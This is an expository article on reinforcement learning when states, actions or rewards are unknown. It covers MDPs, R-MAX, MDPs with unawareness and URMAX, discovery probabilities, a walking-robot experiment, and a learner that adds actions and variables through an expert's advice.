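# Reinforcement learning when states, actions or rewards are not known in advance

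## What reinforcement learning assumes is known

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program, or agent, acts on its surroundings, observes what follows, and receives a numerical reward that scores the result. Its task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. Engineers have used the method to play board games, control robots and fine-tune language models.

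Nearly all reinforcement learning theory assumes that the designer decides beforehand which actions exist, which facts about the surroundings matter, and what counts as success, leaving the agent to learn what its actions do. This is reasonable for chess, where the rules specify all three. It is a demanding assumption for a robot in an unfamiliar building or someone playing a video game without instructions.

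### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a) that assigns a number to each pair of state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), treats this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that affects the future.

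The chapter's example is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It has two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go back and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching on a low battery sometimes drains it completely, and then someone has to rescue the robot, which gives a reward of −3. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, such as searching when the battery is high and recharging when it is low.

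### Discounting, value and the Bellman equation

Most MDPs count a late reward for less than an early one. The agent maximises the return

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of successive steps and γ, the discount, lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for it. With γ below 1 the sum stays finite even if the task never ends, and the agent has a motive to hurry. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the task stops after any given step, so a discount of 0.9 suits an agent that expects about ten more steps.

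Suppose a robot with a discount factor of 0.9 earns a reward of 10 for delivering a parcel upstairs. A safe route delivers it on the third step, which is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. A shorter route delivers it on the second step, but the first step lands on an unlabelled tile that gives some reward r, possibly negative. The shorter route is worth r + 0.9 × 10 = 9 + r, so it is better only if r exceeds −0.9.

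The value function generalises this calculation. It gives the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from a state under a given policy. For the best policy, the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the state it leads to. For the parcel robot, we can calculate these values backwards from the delivery. The last state on the safe route is worth 10 and the one before it 9, so the safe route is worth 8.1 from the start. The tile state is also worth 10, because the next step delivers the parcel, so the tile route is worth 9 + r. The value of the start is the larger of 8.1 and 9 + r.

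The equation also works when the agent can loop back to the same state. In Sutton and Barto's example grid, one square gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent four squares away, so the agent can collect the reward again every five steps. With γ = 0.9, the value of that square satisfies V = 10 + 0.9⁵V, so V is about 24.4.

If the transition probabilities and rewards are known, a computer can solve the equation by value iteration. It starts with any guess at the values, puts the guess into the right-hand side, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so when γ is 0.9, about 22 rounds reduce the error to a tenth of its original size or less.

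### What the agent learns and what the designer supplies

The transition probabilities and rewards are usually not known in advance, and reinforcement learning is designed for this case. A model-based method estimates them from experience and then solves the estimated MDP. A model-free method such as Q-learning doesn't estimate a model. It keeps one number for each pair of state and action, and after every step it moves the number for the pair just visited towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. With either kind of method, the agent can start without knowing what its actions do or what rewards they bring.

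Reinforcement learning cannot begin until someone has specified the states and actions. Q-learning, for example, needs a column in its table for each action before it can store a value there. Sutton and Barto say that choosing the states and actions is "more art than science", and most of their book assumes the choice has already been made. In their driving example, the actions could be movements of the pedals and wheel, torques on the tyres, muscle twitches, or decisions about where to go, and each choice creates a different learning problem. A large neural network that takes camera images as input needs no written list of states, but someone still has to decide what the camera records and which commands the network can issue.

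The agent learns how large the reward is in each situation by receiving it, but the model includes the assumptions that a reward arrives on every step and that more reward means more of what the designer wanted. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take pieces and lose the game. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball, which might touch it repeatedly and neglect the match. Neither failure can be detected from the Bellman equation. Other models drop these assumptions, so the agent sees its reward only sometimes or has to infer it from people.

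### R-MAX and optimism

Even with the lists, the agent must choose between repeating what has worked and giving up reward to try something else. The R-MAX algorithm (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) resolves this dilemma optimistically, by planning as though every action the agent has not yet tried enough would yield the maximum possible reward.

The agent keeps a complete model of the MDP from the start. Initially, every action in every state of the model gives the maximum reward, Rmax, and leads to an invented extra state where every action gives Rmax forever. The agent computes the best policy for this model and follows it for T steps, recording the state each action leads to and the reward it gives. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough, it marks that state-action pair as known, replaces the initial assumptions about the pair with the observed frequencies, and plans again.

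There is no separate rule for when to explore. The proof that none is needed runs as follows. The fictional model never undervalues anything, so the best policy in it looks at least as good as the true best policy. The model departs from reality only at the pairs not yet known. If the agent earns clearly less than it could, then, the shortfall must come from paths that run through unknown pairs, which means the agent is visiting them and learning. For any margin α, either the plan earns within α of the best achievable average, or it hits an unknown pair within T steps with probability at least α/Rmax. The number of pairs is finite and each needs a finite number of visits, so the learning phases run out. Brafman and Tennenholtz conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's average reward comes within 2ε of the best after a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of states,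 the number of actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. (T is the time a good policy needs to show its long-run average.)

A polynomial number of visits can still be very large. The proof requires a number of visits per state-action pair that grows with the cube of 4 × states × T × Rmax / ε. For ten states, T = 10, a maximum reward of 10 and a tolerance of 1, this is 64 billion visits per pair. Practical versions treat the threshold as a setting to choose. One is QR-Max, which Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025) introduce in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* for tasks whose reward depends on the history. It uses the discounted form of the same optimism, in which every untried pair starts with a value of Rmax/(1 − γ).

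For the parcel robot, that is 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. This is far too high, since no delivery is worth more than 10, but it makes the robot cross the tile until it has a decent estimate of r. The robot then compares 9 + r with 8.1. If r turns out to be −2, each crossing has earned it 1.1 less than the safe route would have. A pessimistic robot would avoid that loss by always taking the safe route, but if r were 0, it would lose 0.9 on every delivery.

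Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, observe that optimistic algorithms with strong guarantees have mostly needed too much computation, so cruder exploration dominates in practice. They add a bonus to the reward wherever the predictions of the agent's world model are uncertain. With this bonus, a radio-controlled car learned a difficult parking manoeuvre in 20 trials, though the designers still supplied the reward function and the car's controls.

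### Three kinds of ignorance

Brafman and Tennenholtz's guarantee requires that the agent always recognises the state it has reached, sees the reward it earned, and knows the maximum reward. They believed the agent could do without knowing the maximum if it raised its estimate whenever it received a larger reward, though they conceded that too low an estimate might fail to drive exploration. The algorithm also takes the list of actions as an input. People loosely use "not knowing" for three different things, and separating them helps show what optimism can and cannot fix.

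In one case, the robot knows that the tile exists and that crossing it gives a reward, and only the value of that reward, r, is unknown. The robot can learn r from experience. R-MAX was designed for this kind of ignorance.

Another kind of unknown is a quantity that the agent knows about but cannot observe. Suppose the tile gives 0 when dry and −5 when wet, and is wet half the time. A robot might know all this but have no sensor for water. Murphy distinguishes this case, in which the agent knows the model's parameters but cannot see the state, from that of the uncertain number. The formal model for it is the partially observable MDP, in which the agent assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. If the robot thinks the tile is wet with probability p, the tile route is worth 9 − 5p, which beats the safe route's 8.1 when p is below 0.18.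 At p = 0.5 the robot should take the safe route, but a reliable report of dry weather could lower p enough to make the tile route better. Exact planning is intractable for all but small problems, so programs usually rely on the last few observations or a learned summary of the past.

The remaining kind is unawareness, which means not having a state, action or variable in one's model at all. A robot unaware of wetness sees a tile that sometimes pays 0 and sometimes −5, for no reason it can represent. It averages the payments to −2.5, values the tile route at 6.5, and takes the safe route every time. A million further crossings would only make the −2.5 more precise, and a weather report would be useless to it, having nothing in the model to attach to. (The original R-MAX could do worse. It records the reward from the first visit and keeps it, because in its model the state and action fix the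 payoff. A robot whose first crossing was dry would write down 0 and keep crossing, for a true average of 6.5.)

| Behaviour | Dry tile | Wet tile | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the safe route | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Always cross the tile | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Perceive wetness, cross only when dry | 9 | 8.1 | 8.55 |
| Take the lift | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The ability to perceive wetness is worth 0.45 per delivery. In the last row, the building has a lift that would deliver the parcel on the first step, for a value of 10, but the robot does not know that it can use lifts. No calculation over the two known routes can reveal this option. R-MAX would assign the lift a value of 100, but the model has no entry for it.

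Unknown states are less of an obstacle than unknown actions, as Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) point out in *MDPs with Unawareness*. An agent can reach a new state by doing something familiar, then add that state to its model and treat every action there as untried. It does not discover new actions this way, because it can only perform the actions it already has. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) also study agents that reach states they did not know existed, but they keep the set of actions fixed. They give each new state the average value of the known ones, a less optimistic starting value than R-MAX uses, and prove that the agent's total loss against the best policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof requires that, with high probability, unknown states are no better than the average known state. It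 therefore excludes the most valuable discoveries, since it does not cover problems where unknown states are likely to be better than that average.

Unawareness can in principle be treated as uncertainty over a longer list of actions, but the list soon becomes too long for R-MAX, which has to try every action on it. For a robot, the list could contain every possible motor command, including the one that presses the lift button. Halpern and colleagues accept that such lists are possible in principle, and say that for a mathematician looking for a proof, the potential actions could be a subset of all English texts. But many humanoid robots have more than 20 joints or other independent movements, and three settings for each of 20 already make about 3.5 billion commands to try in every state.

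The same approach can be applied to variables by allowing an unlimited number of hidden states from the start. Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, object that this does not handle new actions, and that hidden states without a meaning give the agent nothing to ask a person about. In their example, a program prescribes a drug until a pharmacologist objects that the patient carries a newly discovered gene, and that carriers suffer harmful side effects. Before this objection, the program had no variable for the gene, so its mistake was not a misjudged probability.

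The parcel robot has no expert to tell it which actions it is missing, but it could still be designed to allow for the possibility that its list of actions is incomplete. Halpern and colleagues do this by adding an explore action, whose only effect is a chance of revealing an action the agent did not know.

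## A model in which the agent can search for actions it does not know

Halpern and colleagues use the term "MDP with unawareness" for an MDP that has an explore action. Exploring leaves the agent in the same state. If it reveals an action, such as taking the lift, the agent can then use that action like any other.

The model contains an ordinary MDP with every state and action that exists. At first, the agent knows only some of the states and, in each of them, only some of the actions. It knows that something may be missing, since otherwise it would have no reason to look for more, but it may not know how much. In that case, an agent that has found five actions in a state can't tell whether to keep looking for a sixth.

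Exploring has its own reward, which may be higher when the agent discovers something. In chess, for example, exploring means thinking, which loses time if it leads nowhere but may be thrilling if the player finds a new idea. The reward for a discovery must be smaller than the largest reward available elsewhere, or the best policy would be to explore forever.

The agent needs this kind of search only for unknown actions, because actions it already knows can lead it to unknown states. How well the agent can do therefore depends on how likely the explore action is to find a new action.

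### The discovery probability

Halpern and colleagues define D(j, t) as the probability that the t-th play of the explore action in a state reveals a new action, given that j actions are still undiscovered there and the previous t − 1 plays revealed nothing. They assume D does not fall as j rises, since a search should be no harder when there is more to find. The hardest case is therefore a single undiscovered action, and most of the theory uses only D(1, t).

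How D changes with t depends on the search. D rises when someone feels for the power button on a new phone, because each failed press leaves less of the surface to try. It stays the same when an agent tests random candidates from a fixed pool. Halpern and colleagues expect D to fall when a mathematician looks for a proof, because repeated failure suggests that no proof exists.

That last argument is not quite right, because D(1, t) already assumes that one action remains to be found, so doubts about whether it exists should not affect it. But failure can still lower D, because it suggests that the missing action is hard to find. Suppose every play has the same chance p of success, and the agent initially treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After t − 1 failures, the agent's probability of success on play t is 1/(t + 1), which is 1/2 for the first play, 1/3 for the second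 and 1/101 for the hundredth.

An agent might get D this way, but the model doesn't include a method for obtaining it. Halpern and colleagues describe D as the agent's subjective probability, but they also make it an input to their algorithm, and in their proofs they assume it is the real frequency of discovery. The algorithm doesn't need to know the number of states, the number of actions or the maximum reward in advance, so D is the main thing the designer still has to provide.

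### When no amount of searching is enough

Halpern and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions. The agent knows the first action and its reward. It also knows that a second action exists and has a higher reward, but not what that action is. The discovery probability is D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)², so the chances of discovering the second action on successive tries are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

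The probability that the first t plays all fail is the product of the separate probabilities of failure. Each factor splits in two:

1 − 1/(t + 1)² = t/(t + 1) × (t + 2)/(t + 1)

Written out, the product is

(1/2 × 3/2) × (2/3 × 4/3) × (3/4 × 5/4) × …

The 3/2 cancels the 2/3, the 4/3 cancels the 3/4, and so on, until only the first and last terms remain. The chance of having found nothing after t plays is (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)), which is 0.75 after one play, about 0.55 after ten and 0.5000005 after a million. It never falls to one half, so however long the agent has explored, it is more likely than not to have found nothing. If the known action were the safe route, worth 8.1 per delivery, and the missing one were the lift, worth 10, no algorithm's expected reward per delivery could exceed the midpoint, 9.05.

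The general result depends on the sum D(1,1) + D(1,2) + D(1,3) + … If the sum is finite, and no single play is certain to succeed, then no algorithm can guarantee a reward close to the best possible. This remains true even if the agent knows all the states, the number of actions, the maximum reward, and everything about the actions it already has. If the sum is infinite, an algorithm exists that comes as close to the best as desired, with any required probability below 1. (In a problem with a single state, the impossibility result uses D(j, t), where j is the number of missing actions.)

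The product of the failure probabilities shrinks to zero exactly when the sum of the success probabilities is infinite. The condition therefore requires that the search would eventually find the last missing action with probability 1. If an agent gives even a 1% chance that its way of searching can never reach the action, its D has a finite sum. The same is true of a robot that looks for new actions only by moving its arms when the lift responds only to speech, because its search can never reach the action it needs.

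How long the agent needs to learn depends on how fast the sum grows. If it grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of plays, learning takes polynomial time. If it grows only like the logarithm of the logarithm, learning takes exponential time. Halpern and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound for this case, so a better algorithm would not help much. The probability 1/(t + 1), derived above from total ignorance of p, gives a sum that grows like the logarithm, so learning takes polynomial time.

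"Polynomial" can be misleading here, because the exponent depends on D. If D(1, t) is 1/(t + 1), the number of plays needed grows in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. If D is a tenth as large, the number of plays grows as the tenth power of 1/δ.

Another example shows the value of knowing how many actions there are. It drops the assumption that a search gets no harder when more actions are missing, and sets D(j, t) = 1/(t + j). An agent that knows there are at most k actions can then find a missing one with probability 1 − δ in (1 − δ)k/δ plays, which is 190 for k = 10 and δ = 0.05. An agent without that bound can never safely stop. After t failures, there could still be 9t missing actions. In that case, the probability of t failures in a row is 90%, and the best missing action could be worth many times anything the agent has found.

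### URMAX and when to stop looking

The algorithm that achieves the positive result is URMAX, which extends R-MAX's optimism about untried actions to the explore action. An ordinary action counts as known after the very large number of plays that R-MAX requires. The explore action counts as known after K0 plays, where K0 is the first M for which

D(1,1) + D(1,2) + … + D(1,M) ≥ ln(4N/δ)

and N is an upper bound on the number of states. URMAX then sets the reward for exploring in that state to minus infinity, so the agent stops looking there.

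The formula follows from the inequality 1 − x ≤ e^(−x), which implies that the probability of M failures in a row, when an action remains to be found, is at most e raised to minus the sum. Once the sum reaches ln(4N/δ), this probability is at most δ/(4N), so the probability of this happening in any of the N states is at most δ/4. The rest of δ covers other ways learning can fail, such as poor estimates of the transition probabilities.

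With ten states, the formula gives these counts for each state:

| Discovery probability D(1, t) | K0 for δ = 0.05 | K0 for δ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 on every play | 669 | 899 |
| 1/(t + 1) | about 1,220 | about 12,200 |
| Falls so that the sum is ln(ln M + 1) | about 10^347 | about 10^3474 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | none | none |

Reducing the risk of failure tenfold takes 230 more plays with a constant D, and ten times as many plays with D = 1/(t + 1). The third row is the exponential case, in which the agent can learn by the theorem but no agent ever would in practice. In the last row, the infinite sum is only about 0.64, so it never reaches ln(4N/δ), which is 6.7 or more. The counts are somewhat higher than necessary. For D = 1/(t + 1), multiplying the failure probabilities directly shows that 799 plays are enough, rather than 1,220.

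If the agent does not know the number of states and actions, the maximum reward or how long a good policy takes to reach its average reward, URMAX starts with small guesses. It restarts with larger ones whenever it meets something that contradicts them, such as an extra state. It also raises them after a while without a contradiction, because they could still be too small, and so it never finishes. Between rounds of testing, it follows its current policy for long enough that the next round cannot lower the average reward by much. With every guess at 10 and a tolerance of 1, this phase lasts about 5 × 10^20 steps. URMAX is a proof that the problem is solvable, but it takes too many steps to run as written.

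The guarantee also depends on D being right. Suppose the designer enters a 0.01 chance of discovery per play when the true chance is 0.0001. The agent gives up on a state after 669 plays, but if there is an undiscovered action there, it has a 94% chance of missing it. The never-ending version explores again in later rounds, so it would probably recover eventually, but the guaranteed time no longer applies.

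Some searches allow a principled choice of D. Halpern and colleagues mention learning to fly a helicopter, where a designer can divide the possible control inputs into a finite set and have the agent test them at random. D is then a constant, the sum grows steadily, and learning takes polynomial time. They add that the same holds wherever the space of potential actions is "finite and understood". But if the designer understands the space that well, the agent already has a list of everything it could do and doesn't know only which entries are good, so it is not unaware in the strong sense.

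### A robot that learns to walk

The first experiment with the model used this weaker kind of unawareness. In *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2016), Rong, Halpern and Saxena had a simulated humanoid robot learn to walk. The robot was a DARwIn-OP, a commercial model about 45 centimetres tall with 20 joint motors. It started at the centre of an arena with a five-metre radius, and its reward for each action was the distance it gained from the centre. Any way of reaching the edge without falling counted as walking.

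An action was a sequence of four postures lasting about half a second. Rong and colleagues kept the number of actions finite by fixing most of the joints and letting six in the legs and ankles take either two or three positions each. With two positions there are 64 postures, and so 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible actions. With three positions there are about 282 billion possible actions. Most of these actions make the robot fall over. An action was useful if it moved the robot and left it standing, and exploring meant testing a candidate action to see whether it was useful.

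In two trials the robot tested candidates at random. In a third, a human expert gave it a rough sequence of directions for some joints, a ready-made action for standing up, and the hint that the mirror image of a useful action is probably useful too. The expert also suggested ten positions for each ankle, because balance depends on the ankle's exact angle. This made the list of candidates much longer, at about 6.6 trillion actions.

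| | Random, two positions | Random, three positions | Expert hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | 16.8 million | 282 billion | 6.6 trillion |
| Useful actions found in 24 hours | 131 | 89 | 180 |
| Best average reward, metres per action | 0.043 | 0.068 | 0.084 |

The robot found more than 15 gaits that took it to the edge of the arena, the best of which moved it backwards. For comparison, Rong and colleagues ran two simpler methods for 24 hours each. Random sequences of actions moved the robot 0.34 metres before it fell. Finding useful actions and repeating each one produced a single stable gait, with a speed of 0.0058 metres per second. URMAX was much faster, at a reported 0.083 metres per second, apparently because it could combine different useful actions into one gait.

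The hints helped, since the robot found the most useful actions in the longest of the three lists. But each condition had only one trial, and the conditions differed in more than the hints. The paper is also inconsistent in places. It says that dividing the joints more finely led to more useful actions, but its figures show a fall from 131 to 89. It gives the best gait's speed as 0.084 metres per second, but the table gives the same number in metres per action. If the table is right, the speed was about 0.17 metres per second, half the best known for this robot.

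For random search, Rong and colleagues set D to the number of useful actions divided by the number of possible ones. The agent can't know this ratio before it searches, because it doesn't yet know how many actions are useful. It could instead assume the worst case, in which only one useful action remains. With two positions per joint, the 130 states in the experiment and δ = 0.05, K0 is then about 155 million plays per state, or two and a half years of simulated movement. The trials, which lasted a day, show that the approach can find good gaits quickly, but the guarantee of near-optimal play does not cover them.

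Rong and colleagues assume that with an expert's help, D(1, t) is always at least some β above zero, however many attempts have failed. The time needed then depends on the number of useful actions rather than the number of possible ones. It also depends on 1/β, so a less helpful expert saves less time. With bad hints, the robot did worse than with random search.

The 2020 version of *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* includes a case where the floor, β, follows from a proof. The case uses an earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng, which learns to fly a helicopter from a teacher's demonstrations. If a useful action is a flight nearly as good as the teacher's, and one play of the explore action consists of a set number of rounds of that algorithm, the algorithm's guarantee provides a value for β. But by the paper's formula, a single play would need hundreds of trillions of rounds for a problem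 with ten states, five actions, ten-step flights, a maximum reward of 10 and a tolerance of 1.

### Unknown states and the homeland condition

Zhu and colleagues study agents that are unaware of some states rather than some actions. Their example is a spacecraft that leaves its home planet after exploring it. The agent learns over T episodes of H steps each, and every episode begins in the same familiar state. When it reaches an unfamiliar state, it takes the action with the highest average value across the states it knows. After the episode, it adds the new state to its table and fills in the entries with averages.

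Halpern and colleagues promise good performance only after some period of learning. Zhu and colleagues bound the regret, which is the total reward lost over all the episodes in comparison with an agent that knew the best policy from the start. With S states and A actions, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound is

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

The first two terms are the bound for the algorithm that Zhu and colleagues adapted, which knows all the states. The last term comes from not knowing them. Zhu and colleagues say their bound matches those of the best methods for known states, but this holds only with at least H × S actions. With 100 states and ten-step episodes, that means 1,000 actions. If there are only five actions, the last term is about 14 times the first.

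This model assumes that every action, in every state, has at least a certain chance of leading to every other state. For 10,000 episodes of ten steps and δ = 0.05, the minimum chance is about 0.4%. With high probability, the agent then meets all the states within the first 100 episodes, whatever it does. The model has no explicit discovery probability, but this assumption has the same effect as keeping the earlier model's discovery probability at or above a constant. Most real environments don't satisfy it. For example, a robot in a corridor can move to the next room but not to every room in the building, and it may never enter a locked room by accident.

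Zhu and colleagues' homeland condition, which requires that unknown states are rarely better than the average known one, is harder to accept. They defend it by arguing that exploring an unfamiliar world is risky and that very valuable states can still exist. But the condition has to hold again each time the known world grows, so the average value of the known states can never rise as the agent explores. This suits a spacecraft leaving a comfortable planet, but not an agent that starts far from its goal, because the states get better as it approaches. The parcel robot's safe route breaks the condition, since its first three states are worth 8.1, 9 and 10 by the discounted values used earlier.

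The condition also affects how the algorithm behaves. The algorithm keeps an upper estimate of each state's value, which updates can lower but never raise. A new state's estimate starts at the average of the others. Suppose the agent has learned that the states around it are worth about 3, and then finds a new one worth 10. Its estimate for that state will stay at or below 3 however often it returns, so it may stop going there.

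Zhu and colleagues prove that any starting value below the average would be too low in some environments, but they do not show that the average is the best choice. The algorithm they adapted starts every state at H, the most an agent can earn in an episode. Starting new states at H as well would keep the estimates valid without any homeland condition. The agent might then spend longer on worthless discoveries, but it would not dismiss valuable ones.

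Halpern and colleagues published a mathematical model of unknown unknowns in reinforcement learning fifteen years before the paper, and Innes and Lascarides published another in 2019. In the Halpern model, the agent begins with only a subset of the states and actions. The paper cites neither model and wrongly describes itself as the first. Its contribution is narrower, a bound on what the agent loses while it is still discovering states.

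### Putting a value on the unforeseeable

URMAX explores until it reaches K0, whatever a discovery might be worth. A person deciding whether to look for a better route to work would also consider how good the present one is. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, build this into a model of an agent with beliefs about what causes what. The agent can't assign probabilities to the possibilities it has not thought of. It can, however, have a rough idea of how likely each action is to surprise it, written ξ(a), and of how much such a surprise would be worth, written v*. The value of an action a is then

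ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (the value of a according to the agent's current beliefs)

Any action can lead to a surprise in this model, so there is no separate explore action. Suppose the parcel robot can spend one step pressing an unfamiliar panel and take the safe route if nothing happens. The delay lowers the value of the route from 8.1 to 7.29. If the chance of a surprise is 0.1, pressing the panel is worth 0.1v* + 6.56, which exceeds 8.1 only when v* is more than about 15.4. No single delivery is worth more than 10, so the robot should press the panel only if the discovery would also help with later deliveries. If the best known route were worth just 5, any v* above 9.5 would be enough, so in this model an agent has more reason to explore when its known options are poor.

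An agent that leaves out v* can stay wrong indefinitely. The paper describes an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before every dawn, believing that the sun would not rise without it. Since they never miss a day, they never see evidence against the belief. The paper contrasts them with a colonial governor who pays a bounty for dead cobras without considering that people might breed the snakes to collect it. The policy leads to more snakes, which he cannot explain with his existing beliefs, so he revises those beliefs. He is no more open-minded than the tribe, but his mistake happens to produce evidence that he is wrong. If the tribe put a high enough value on surprise, they would skip the ritual once to see what happened.

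This model still takes ξ, v* and the rule for updating ξ after each observation as given. It builds on work in economics on where such numbers could come from. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) shows how a person's choices can reveal how likely they think they are to discover unknown consequences, and what utility they assign to those consequences. An economist can use this method to measure beliefs a person already has, but not to determine what a robot should believe.

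West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, suggests treating unawareness as a shortage of thinking time. An agent may know all the relevant facts without having worked out what follows from them, and West argues that this kind of unawareness can be bounded and estimated. This fits the chess player, whose missing moves follow from rules they already know. It helps less with a robot that has never encountered a lift, because the robot could not work out what the panel does by thinking longer.

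*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* argues that the standard formalisms of machine learning leave out Knightian uncertainty, the economists' term for uncertainty that nobody can quantify. If uncertainty about missing actions is of this kind, there is no correct D to give to URMAX, and its stopping count K0 has no meaning. The designer could still arrange for someone who knows the missing action to tell the agent about it.

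## A learner that finds missing actions and state variables by asking an expert

Innes and Lascarides' agent learns by acting while an expert watches, and the two exchange short messages that can add an action or a variable to the agent's model. The agent makes discoveries through these messages, whereas Halpern and colleagues' explore action leaves open how a discovery happens.

An expert is useful because practice alone may never reveal which actions and state variables are missing. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper from the same group, gives the example of an agent that grows barley. One year the crop is deformed, and a neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide protects against it. The agent could have planted barley for decades without thinking of a fungus or a fungicide.

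### States made of variables

Innes and Lascarides use a factored MDP, in which a state consists of one value for each of several variables. In Coffee-Robot, the smaller of their two test problems, a robot buys coffee at a café and takes it to its owner. If it is raining and the robot has no umbrella, the robot gets wet. There are six variables with two values each: whether the owner has coffee, whether the robot has coffee, whether it is raining, whether the robot is wet, whether the robot has an umbrella, and where the robot is. That makes 2⁶ = 64 states and, with four actions, 256 state-action pairs.

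Factoring reduces the number of probabilities the agent must learn, because each variable usually depends on only a few others. Whether the robot is wet after a move might depend on whether it was wet before, whether it is raining and whether it has an umbrella, which takes eight probabilities to describe. If each of the six variables depended on three variables, the agent would need 48 probabilities per action, while a plain table of transitions between 64 states needs 64 × 63 = 4,032. Because the agent does not know in advance which variables influence which, it assigns a probability to every plausible set of influences, or parent set, for each variable and action, and updates these probabilities from experience.

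The reward also depends on only some of the variables. It has no randomness, so the same values always bring the same reward.

At the start, the agent has only part of this model. In Coffee-Robot it knows one variable, whether the owner has coffee, and one action, moving. It can't observe a variable or perform an action that it is unaware of. Once the expert mentions one, the agent can observe or perform it immediately, but it can't check a new variable's past values.

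### Better actions, conflicting advice and impossible rewards

The expert interrupts only when the agent is doing badly. More than μ steps must have passed since the last advice, and a better action must have been available in the step just taken. One of two further conditions must also hold: the agent's average return is below the best possible by more than a tolerance β, or the current episode has lasted more than κ steps. The condition on episode length matters because a robot that does not know how to buy coffee may never finish an episode. When these conditions are met, the expert names the better action, and the agent adds it to its list if it is new. In the experiments, μ was 10, κ was 50 and β was normally 0.1.

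The expert's phrasing affects whether the learner can use the advice and whether the advice is true. Innes and Lascarides give the example "When it is raining, take your umbrella instead of your sun hat", which a robot with no concept of rain can't use. A full description of the situation would be worse, since it could contain dozens of unfamiliar variables. Advice limited to concepts the robot already has could be false. If the robot can tell only that it is at home, the advice becomes "when you are at home, take the umbrella", which is wrong on dry days.

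The expert therefore says that taking the umbrella would have been better in the last step. The expert uses "the last step" to mean the whole situation, including the rain, but the robot takes it to mean only what it perceives, which is that it is at home.

The robot records the advice in two forms. The cautious form is that the robot can take an umbrella, and that doing so is better than taking the sun hat in at least one situation that looks like this one. This stays true whatever the robot later learns. The bold form is that the umbrella is better in every situation that looks like this one. The robot acts on the bold form until doing so causes trouble.

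Suppose the next day is dry, the robot takes the umbrella, and the expert says the sun hat would have been better. The two days look identical to the robot, so the two pieces of advice conflict. The robot concludes that it is missing a variable and asks which one differed between the two days. The expert answers "rain". The robot drops the bold forms and keeps the cautious ones, which were always true.

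The expert needs to name only one variable, even if several differed. That variable is always new to the robot, because every variable the robot already had took the same value both times. An agent missing 13 variables can therefore ask this question at most 13 times.

Rewards can also reveal a missing variable. Suppose the robot believes that its reward depends only on whether the owner has coffee, but it gets a smaller reward for a delivery when it arrives wet. No function of coffee alone fits both rewards, so the robot asks what else the reward depends on, and the expert tells it about wetness. With the same rule, the parcel robot would ask a question when the tile's rewards varied, instead of averaging them.

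This reasoning works only because the rewards are not random. If the tile's reward were random, the robot would ask about a variable that does not exist. The older U-Tree algorithm also uses differences in reward to tell situations apart, but only with observations the agent can already make.

### Turning old beliefs into new priors

The agent can easily add a new action to its model. It has never performed the action, so it starts a new model of the action's effects and doesn't change its models of other actions. Adding a new state variable is harder, because it could influence any of the other variables and the agent has no record of its past values.

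The agent could try to estimate the missing values, but it would have to go through its whole history repeatedly. It could instead use only the data collected since it learned about rain to judge explanations that involve rain, and use all the data to judge the others. But a longer record is less probable under almost any model, so this would favour the explanations that involve rain, which are judged on less data.

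Innes and Lascarides discard the old data but keep the conclusions. Each parent set without the new variable keeps 1 − ρ of its old probability. The remaining share, ρ, goes to a copy of that set with the new variable added. In the experiments ρ was 0.1. Suppose the robot has two theories about what determines whether it is wet after a move, and then hears about rain:

| Wetness depends on | Before | After |
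|---|---|---|
| Earlier wetness | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Earlier wetness and location | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Earlier wetness and rain | not considered | 0.08 |
| Earlier wetness, location and rain | not considered | 0.02 |

The agent converts its old transition estimates into priors too, and a parameter K determines how much weight they get relative to new data. It also keeps its value function. At first it assumes that rain doesn't affect a state's value, and it corrects this as it gains experience.

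In the table, the first theory is four times as likely as the second both before and after the discovery. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, derive this rule from axioms about rational choice. In ordinary Bayesian updating, evidence eliminates some possibilities, and their probability moves to the remaining ones in proportion to what each already had. When a person becomes aware of new possibilities, probability moves in reverse, from the old possibilities to the new ones, again in proportion, so the ratios between the old ones do not change. One of their examples is the arrival of syphilis in Europe, which added a new consequence to an act whose other risks people already knew.

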